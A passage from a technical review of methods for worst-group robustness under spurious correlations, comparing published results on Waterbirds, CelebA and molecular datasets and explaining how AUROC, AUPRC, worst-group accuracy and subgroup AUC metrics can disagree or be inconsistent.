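| SAGE | None | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| Prototypes, class-balanced | None | Possibly for tuning | 94.1% | 84.6% | To and colleagues |
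| JTT | None | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | Luo and colleagues |
| SSA | None | To train the predictor, and for tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | Jo and colleagues |
| DFR | None | To refit the last layer, and for tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Prototypes, group-balanced | None | To fit the prototypes, and for tuning | 94.1% | 90.3% | To and colleagues |
| Group DRO | All | For tuning | 90.6% | 89.3% | Jo and colleagues |
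| PDE | All | For tuning | 90.3% | 91.0% | Jo and colleagues |

Luo and colleagues claim the best results among methods without any group labels, but they leave out XRM. XRM scores 89.1% on CelebA, 3.4 points above SAGE, and 88.1% on Waterbirds, 1.4 points below SAGE.

On Waterbirds, differences of a few points between papers mean little. Group DRO with true training labels scores 89.9% in one of these comparisons and 91.4% in another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list it at 78.6%, a figure they take from an earlier benchmark. The baselines differ even more. ACE's 70.9%, for example, comes from an experiment in which ERM scored only 51.1%. On CelebA, by contrast, the four figures for Group DRO are within half a point of each other.

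### When the minority group itself changes

All these methods assume that the minority group looks the same in deployment as in training and only becomes more common. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when its appearance changes. In their shifted version of CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training data and all wear glasses in the test data. In shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in the training data and seabirds in the test data. Every method they compared used group labels for the training data. One baseline, LISA, trains on blends of examples from different groups.

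| Method | CelebA | CelebA, shifted | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 89.2% | 79.1% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

PDE had the best worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA but fell 34.7 percentage points on the shifted version, although its shifted result varied by 11.2 points between runs. Group DRO appears to improve on shifted Waterbirds only because the original dataset contains wrong species labels. Its shifted result is 2.4 points lower than the 94.1% it reached on the original with corrected labels.

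A plausible explanation for the difference between the two datasets is that, once the blond men with glasses are gone, every man with glasses in the training data has dark hair. This creates a new spurious feature that the group labels don't record. The seabirds may be easier because the training data still contain correctly labeled seabirds on water.

Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO to allow for such changes. For each training image, their method finds a nearby point in feature space where the loss is higher and trains the last layer on that point instead. The permitted distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ training images, so it is about seven times as large for blond men as for dark-haired women. The method helped most on shifted CelebA but still lost 18 points there.

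### No counterexamples under a complete correlation

Giving more weight to the blond men in the training data could not teach a network about blond men with glasses, because the data contained none. A complete correlation removes whole groups in the same way. If every waterbird in the source data is on water, Group DRO has no loss to measure for waterbirds on land, and SSA finds no examples of that group even if it predicts every background correctly. The errors that JTT and XRM collect are then blurred birds, unusual species and wrong labels, and giving them more weight does not remove the correlation between bird and background.

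DFR and the prototype method can avoid this limit if their validation data contain the missing groups, but someone must first collect and label those counterexamples. Luo and colleagues use a version of MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs, in which the training images show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 64.2% for ERM and 64.6% for JTT, a difference well within the variation between runs. DFR, whose validation images included shelves, reached 72.8%. SAGE reached 79.1% without such images, presumably in part because its image generator was trained on far more photographs than the training set contains.

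## What each metric shows and hides

Worst-group accuracy, the main metric for methods that guess group labels, requires a threshold to turn each classifier score into a label. Qu and colleagues instead judged EXPLOR mainly by low-recall AUPRC, and Lee and colleagues judged their X-ray classifiers by AUROC. Both metrics depend only on how a classifier ranks the examples, but the classifier with the higher AUROC can have the lower low-recall AUPRC.

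### Definitions

At a given threshold, let TP and FN be the numbers of positives above and below it, and FP and TN the numbers of negatives above and below it. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are really positive, and recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate, but precision can rise or fall.

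The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, use an equivalent definition, the probability that a random positive $x^+$ scores higher than a random negative $x^-$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\big[f(x^+)>f(x^-)\big].$$

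AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If $P(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$, AUPRC and its low-recall version are

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\int_0^1 P(r)\,dr,\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}_{R<\tau}=\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau P(r)\,dr.$$

Dividing by $\tau$ gives a perfect ranking a score of 1 at any limit. On a finite test set, averaging the precision at each positive's rank estimates AUPRC. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC close to the share of positives in the test set.

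### Two rankings of the same examples

Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 900 negatives. Model A ranks 10 negatives first, then all 100 positives, then the other negatives. Model B ranks 50 positives first, then 90 negatives, then the other 50 positives, then the other negatives.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| AUPRC | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AUPRC below recall 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
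| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 1.1% | 10% |

Every positive in A outranks 890 of the 900 negatives. In B, half of the positives outrank all the negatives and the other half outrank 810. A therefore has the higher AUROC, but its first positive is in eleventh place, where precision is 1/11. A chemist who can test 20 molecules would find 10 active ones with A and 20 with B. A doctor who has to find 95 of the 100 cases would examine 105 patients with A and 185 with B.

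McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both areas in terms of the false-positive rate. If $t$ is the score of a random positive, $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ the false-positive rate at that threshold and $\pi$ the share of positives, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{\Pr[f(x)>t]}\right].$$

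The only difference that depends on the model is the denominator, the share of all examples that score above $t$. In A, the false-positive rate is 1.1% at every positive. But the denominator is very small near the top of the ranking, so the ten errors lower precision far more at the first positive than at the last.

McDermott and colleagues also consider swapping a negative with the positive directly below it. Each such swap adds the same amount to AUROC, here 1/90,000, but the gain in AUPRC depends on position. If the $k$-th positive is in place $n$, the swap raises its precision from $k/n$ to $k/(n-1)$. For the first positive in second place, precision rises from 50% to 100%, while for the fiftieth positive in place 101, it rises by only about half a percentage point.

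According to their theorem, the higher of two such corrections always adds more to AUPRC, but this does not hold for every ranking. Suppose a ranking has 10 negatives, then 50 positives, one negative and one positive. Moving the first positive up one place raises its precision by 0.9 points, while moving the last one up raises it by 1.3 points. The gain equals the positive's current precision divided by the number of examples above it. Higher corrections therefore add more when precision is similar at both positions, but not when the top of the ranking is mostly negatives.

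### Restricting AUROC by recall

AUROC can also cover only part of the recall range. Let $F(r)$ be the false-positive rate at recall $r$. The counterpart of low-recall AUPRC uses the region below the limit:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{R<\tau}=1-\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau F(r)\,dr.$$

This metric is the area to the right of the ROC curve and below the height $\tau$, divided by $\tau$, with recall on the vertical axis. At $\tau=1$ it is the ordinary AUROC. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores $1-\tau/2$, so at $\tau=0.2$ a score of 0.9 is no better than chance. Without the division, a perfect ranking would score only 0.2 at that $\tau$.

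One can instead use the region above the limit and divide by $1-\tau$, which gives a random ranking a score of $(1-\tau)/2$. Other definitions limit the false-positive rate rather than recall. The choice of region can reverse a comparison. Below a recall of 0.2, A scores 0.989 and B scores 1, but above a recall of 0.8, A still scores 0.989 and B scores only 0.90. The low-recall gap of 0.011 is also much smaller than the gap of 0.53 in low-recall AUPRC, because ten errors are few among 900 negatives but many among the first 20 positives.

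The false-positive rate at 95% recall, $F(0.95)$, is a single point on this curve. Because $F$ never falls as recall rises, the normalised AUROC is at most $1-F(0.95)$ over the range above 95% recall and at least $1-F(0.95)$ over the range below it.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report both AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall. The task is to detect images of unknown classes that share a background with known ones, such as a cat on grass when the training images show dogs on grass. Their method, SPROD, measures how far an image's features are from several average points per class, with separate points for training images that a first round misclassified. Averaged over their benchmarks, it improves on the second-best method by 4.7% in AUROC and 9.3% in the false-positive rate.

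A detector can reach 95% recall while rejecting a whole group. In the Waterbirds training data, the two minority groups, which show birds on the wrong background, together make up 5.0% of the images. If images of known classes count as positives, a detector could reject almost all of these birds and still reach 95% recall at these proportions.

### When the errors fall in one group

Suppose that waterbirds are the positives, and that the ten negatives at the top of A's ranking are all landbirds on water, a group with only 20 test images. With the threshold just below the lowest-ranked positive, A's false-positive rate is 1.1% overall but 50% for landbirds on water. Its accuracy is 99%, and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. If B's 90 misplaced negatives are spread over the landbird groups in proportion to their size, then with its threshold set the same way, B has 91% accuracy and 90% worst-group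 accuracy. A does better on both full-curve metrics, but B is much safer if landbirds on water become common.

When the 20 landbirds on water are compared with all the positives, A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. For the other 880 negatives, it is 1. The overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by the number of negatives in each group.

Borkan and colleagues developed metrics of this kind for classifiers of toxic comments, which can learn to treat the names of frequently attacked groups as signs of toxicity. They compare a group with the background, meaning all other examples:

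| Metric | Negatives | Positives | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | The classifier separates the labels poorly within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Group | Background | The group is likely to have many false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Group | The group is likely to have many false negatives |

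Call the three values $A_S$, $A_{BPSN}$ and $A_{BNSP}$, and let $A_B$ be the AUROC within the background. If the group supplies a share $u$ of the negatives and $v$ of the positives, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=uv\,A_S+u(1-v)\,A_{BPSN}+(1-u)v\,A_{BNSP}+(1-u)(1-v)\,A_B.$$

If the group makes up 2% of both, a BPSN AUC of zero lowers the overall AUROC by only 0.02.

Calculating AUROC separately in each group can also miss the problem. Suppose an X-ray classifier scores patients without a drain 0.2 if the lung is healthy and 0.6 if it has collapsed, and scores patients with a drain 0.7 and 0.9. Both groups have an AUROC of 1. Yet every patient with a drain and a healthy lung scores higher than every patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, so the BPSN AUC for the drain group is zero and no single threshold classifies both groups correctly. The AUROC for measurement tampering is also a within-group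 score, because it compares only cases in which all measurements are positive.

A shift in scores too small to mix up positives and negatives leaves all three AUCs at 1. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which for positives is

$$\frac12-\Pr\big[f(x_B^+)>f(x_G^+)\big],$$

where $x_B^+$ is a random positive from the background and $x_G^+$ one from the group. It is zero if each is equally likely to score higher. Even this does not detect every difference. If a group's scores are more widely spread but have the same average and do not overlap across labels, none of their metrics changes. All of them also need reliable labels and a list of groups.

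### The share of positives

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of positives in the data. With recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.95 on balanced data, 0.67 if 10% of examples are positive, and only 0.15 if 1% are. AUROC does not change if the score distributions within each class stay the same, because it is computed from pairs of one positive and one negative. An artificially balanced test set can therefore give a good estimate of AUROC but a very misleading estimate of precision in use.

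This independence holds under label shift but not under subgroup shift. If landbirds on water grew from 20 of the 900 negatives to half of them, A's AUROC would fall from 0.989 to 0.75. The AUROC for landbirds on water against all waterbirds would stay at 0.5 if the mix of waterbirds stayed the same.

For the same reason, AUPRC values from datasets with different prevalence are not comparable. The enrichment factor, common in drug discovery, divides precision by prevalence. Below a recall of 0.2, the average enrichment is 4.7 for ranking A and 10 for ranking B. On a dataset where 80% of the molecules are active, even a perfect model could reach an enrichment of only 1.25.

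### Why AUPRC can favour some groups

McDermott and colleagues argue that having few positives is not in itself a reason to prefer AUPRC over AUROC, and that AUPRC can favour groups with a high prevalence of positives. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend AUPRC over AUROC for data with few positives, 167 of them without a citation.

Their theorem assumes a model is perfectly calibrated for one group, so that, for example, 30% of the group's examples with a score of 0.3 are positive. As the share of positives in this group approaches zero, the single correction that would most improve AUPRC almost certainly involves two examples from the other group, because AUPRC depends most on high-scoring examples and the low-prevalence group has few of them.

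They tested this on simulated scores for two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, they repeatedly corrected whichever adjacent pair would most improve the chosen metric. In another, they drew 15 small random rearrangements at each step and kept the best one. Optimizing AUROC improved both groups together, while optimizing AUPRC improved the 5% group much more and, in the second experiment, lowered the AUROC of the 1% group. That experiment had 100 examples per group, so the AUROC of the 1% group depended on about one positive. They repeated it on 20 random datasets, which helps, but the setting is still extreme.

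The effect was mild on real data. McDermott and colleagues trained XGBoost models on four datasets, on subjects such as income and hospital care, and grouped people by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, AUPRC tended to favour the high-prevalence group more when the difference in prevalence was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.905.

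Spurious correlations create much larger differences in prevalence between groups. In the Waterbirds training data, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. Choosing a waterbird classifier by AUPRC could therefore favor one that ranks the images with water better but neglects waterbirds on land. The theorem does not prove this for real networks, which are rarely perfectly calibrated, but it is a good reason to calculate accuracy or cross-group AUROC as well.

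McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, when missed positives have serious consequences, or when several groups must benefit equally. They recommend AUPRC when false positives have serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing molecules for drug trials. The AUPRC recommendation supports Qu and colleagues' emphasis on the top of the ranking, though not necessarily a limit of 0.2. A laboratory that can test only 50 molecules could directly measure precision among the 50 top-ranked ones.

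### EXPLOR's results by metric

Qu and colleagues tested EXPLOR on Ames, a dataset for predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. The table gives results for the clustered splits, in per cent.

| Method | AUPRC below recall 0.2 | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.54 | 77.39 | 72.77 |
| D-BAT | 90.04 | 78.57 | 76.24 |
| EXPLOR | 95.52 | 79.74 | 76.24 |

D-BAT beats ERM by 3.5 points on AUROC and 1.2 on AUPRC but loses by 4.5 points at low recall. It ranks the full list of molecules better but makes more mistakes near the top. EXPLOR ties with D-BAT on AUROC, so its advantage over D-BAT on this dataset is almost entirely among the highest-ranked molecules.

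On hERG and A549, D-BAT also beats ERM on AUROC and loses to it at low recall, but the low-recall differences are within the standard errors. On CYP2D6, D-BAT beats ERM on all three metrics. EXPLOR's lead over the next-best method is usually larger at low recall. On A549, for example, it is 7.0 points at low recall and 2.1 points on AUROC.

In the scaffold-split comparisons, DivDis and FixMatch had unlabelled test molecules to train on, while EXPLOR and ERM did not. The averages below cover hERG, A549, CYP2D6 and Ames, and EXPLOR uses XGBoost teachers.

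| Method | AUPRC below recall 0.2 | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| DivDis | 87.7 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| FixMatch | 86.9 | 50.4 | 70.2 |
| EXPLOR | 97.2 | 80.0 | 77.5 |

DivDis does worse than ERM on every metric, even with the extra data. These datasets have no known spurious feature, so the result is weak evidence of how DivDis performs on the problems it was designed for. Qu and colleagues also averaged five DivDis models and used a single target label for supervision.

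On two TableShift datasets, home-equity credit (HELOC) and hospital readmission, the order again depends on the metric. Each cell gives AUPRC below recall 0.2, then full AUPRC, then AUROC.

| Method | HELOC | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.74 / 77.37 / 73.71 | 84.35 / 67.56 / 67.06 |
| DivDis | 85.50 / 82.47 / 83.55 | 83.22 / 65.95 / 65.28 |
| FixMatch | 77.76 / 72.22 / 74.29 | 67.84 / 56.54 / 55.78 |
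| EXPLOR | 91.72 / 84.02 / 83.11 | 67.57 / 63.62 / 63.65 |

On HELOC, DivDis beats ERM by almost ten points on AUROC but does no better at low recall. EXPLOR matches DivDis on AUROC and leads it by six points at low recall. For hospital readmission, ERM scores best on all three metrics. EXPLOR trails it by 3.4 points on AUROC and by 16.8 at low recall, which is the region that matters most in drug screening and where EXPLOR does worst on this dataset.

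### Checking whether the scores fit together

Because the metrics describe the same ranking, some combinations of values are impossible. Several of EXPLOR's published comparisons fail such checks.

On the test set for core EC50, a measure of drug potency, the results table gives EXPLOR an average precision of 69.0% up to a recall of 0.2 and 93.1% up to 0.3. These figures can't both be right, because the average precision between 0.2 and 0.3 would have to be 141%. A swap of values between datasets in the table would explain this.

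Another example is SAM, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss, on the dataset of lead exposure in children. Its AUROC is 50%, the same as random guessing, but its AUPRC below a recall of 0.2 is 95%. The classifier probably gives every child the same score. The precision-recall curve of such a classifier has only one real point, at full recall, where precision equals prevalence. Software often adds a second point with a recall of zero and a precision of 1. If half of the examples are positive, a straight line between the two points gives averages of 97.5%, 95%, 92.5% and 75% for recall limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, which are exactly SAM's scores. Averaging the precision at each positive would give about 50% at all four limits.

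In the same column, ERM has an AUROC of 78.4% and an AUPRC of 23.6%. If half of the examples were positive, a ranking with that AUROC would have an AUPRC well above 50%. The methods in this column therefore cannot all have been scored on the same test set in the same way, so their scores can't be compared.

A further check follows from the formulas of McDermott and colleagues. The share of examples above a threshold is never more than one, so

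$$\mathrm{AUPRC}\le 1-(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

On the CYP2D6 scaffold split, Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, averages 84.5% precision up to a recall of 0.3 but only 27.8% over the whole range. Its precision must therefore average 3.5% over the rest of the curve, which is possible only if at most about 5% of the molecules are active. With so few active molecules, EXPLOR's AUROC of 70.5% would limit its AUPRC to 72.1%, but its published AUPRC is 73.6%.

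These inconsistencies make the full AUPRC values on the scaffold splits doubtful for at least some baselines. On the Ames scaffold split, for example, D-BAT beats ERM at low recall (99.04 against 98.04) and on AUROC (83.82 against 82.02) but loses by almost 16 points on full AUPRC. This pattern is the opposite of D-BAT's on the clustered splits, and it may come from the calculation rather than the ranking. The clustered Ames results show no such contradiction.

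### Worst-group accuracy against precision

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. One reason is that all examples in a group share a label, so accuracy on a group of positives is the same as recall, and a classifier can raise recall by calling more examples positive.

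The group sizes in the CelebA training data show how large the cost can be. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,387 blond men | 45% | 85% |
| 22,880 blond women | 95% | 95% |
| 138,503 people with dark hair (two groups) | 98% | 92% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 45% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| Precision for "blond" | 89% | 67% |

Classifier 2 finds 555 more blond men but mislabels about 8,300 more dark-haired people as blond. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which worst-group accuracy does not take into account. *WILDS* (2020) notes the same drawback for its dataset of online comments, where worst-group accuracy treats false positives and false negatives equally.

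*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) also reports group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the group accuracies. If both dark-haired groups have the accuracy in the table, group-balanced accuracy is 84% for Classifier 1 and 91% for Classifier 2. This metric gives small groups more influence than average accuracy does, but very high accuracy on one group can still offset very low accuracy on another.

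Yang and colleagues found that when no group labels were available, choosing models by worst-class accuracy (the accuracy on whichever label the model handles worst) worked surprisingly well. It would not have helped in the CelebA example, where both classifiers score about 92% on it because blond women far outnumber blond men.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) points out that a combination of attributes, such as race, income and gender, often determines who is worst off, and predefined groups can miss it. The paper therefore measures the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size that chosen attributes can describe. Without that restriction, any classifier with a 3% error rate would have zero accuracy on its worst 3% of examples, so the metric would give no information beyond the error rate. The metric still requires someone to choose the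 attributes.

### Noise in small groups

An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, the standard error of accuracy is 3.7 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 2.2 at 90%. A two-point difference between methods on this group can easily be due to chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

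Taking the minimum over groups biases measured worst-group accuracy downward. If a classifier is 90% accurate in each of four groups and each group has 100 test images, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 87%. With ten such groups, it will average about 85%. A method can therefore look worse because its test set has more groups. Trying many training settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group validation score biases that score upward, because the best score is partly due to luck.

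*WILDS* tripled the test set for its comments dataset to measure worst-group accuracy more precisely, and left out one identity, psychiatric or mental illness, because it had too little data. For "other religions", the test set contains 2,980 comments with one label and 520 with the other. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for the smaller group is still two points. Leaving out a small group avoids a noisy score, but it also excludes that group from the guarantee that worst-group accuracy is supposed to provide.

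Low-recall AUPRC has a similar weakness, because it depends on few examples even when the test set is large. Moving a single negative from the bottom of Model B's ranking to the top would lower its low-recall AUPRC (recall below 0.2) from 1.00 to 0.87, but its AUROC by only 0.001. One wrong label could have the same effect.

### Choosing a metric

| Question | Metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
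| Will the few examples that someone can afford to check be positive? | Low-recall AUPRC, or precision among the number to be checked | Positives further down, including entire groups |
| How many false alarms come with finding nearly all positives? | False-positive rate at 95% recall, or AUROC above a stated recall | A group that falls within the missing 5% |
| How often will an alarm be right in use? | Precision at the prevalence expected in use | Missed positives |
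| How well does the classifier order positives and negatives overall? | AUROC | Errors at the top of the list or in small groups |
| Does a spurious feature push one group's negatives above other people's positives? | BPSN AUC | Shifts too small to change the order |
| How low could average accuracy fall if the known groups changed in size? | Worst-group accuracy, with the number of examples in each group | Low precision, and groups that nobody has defined |
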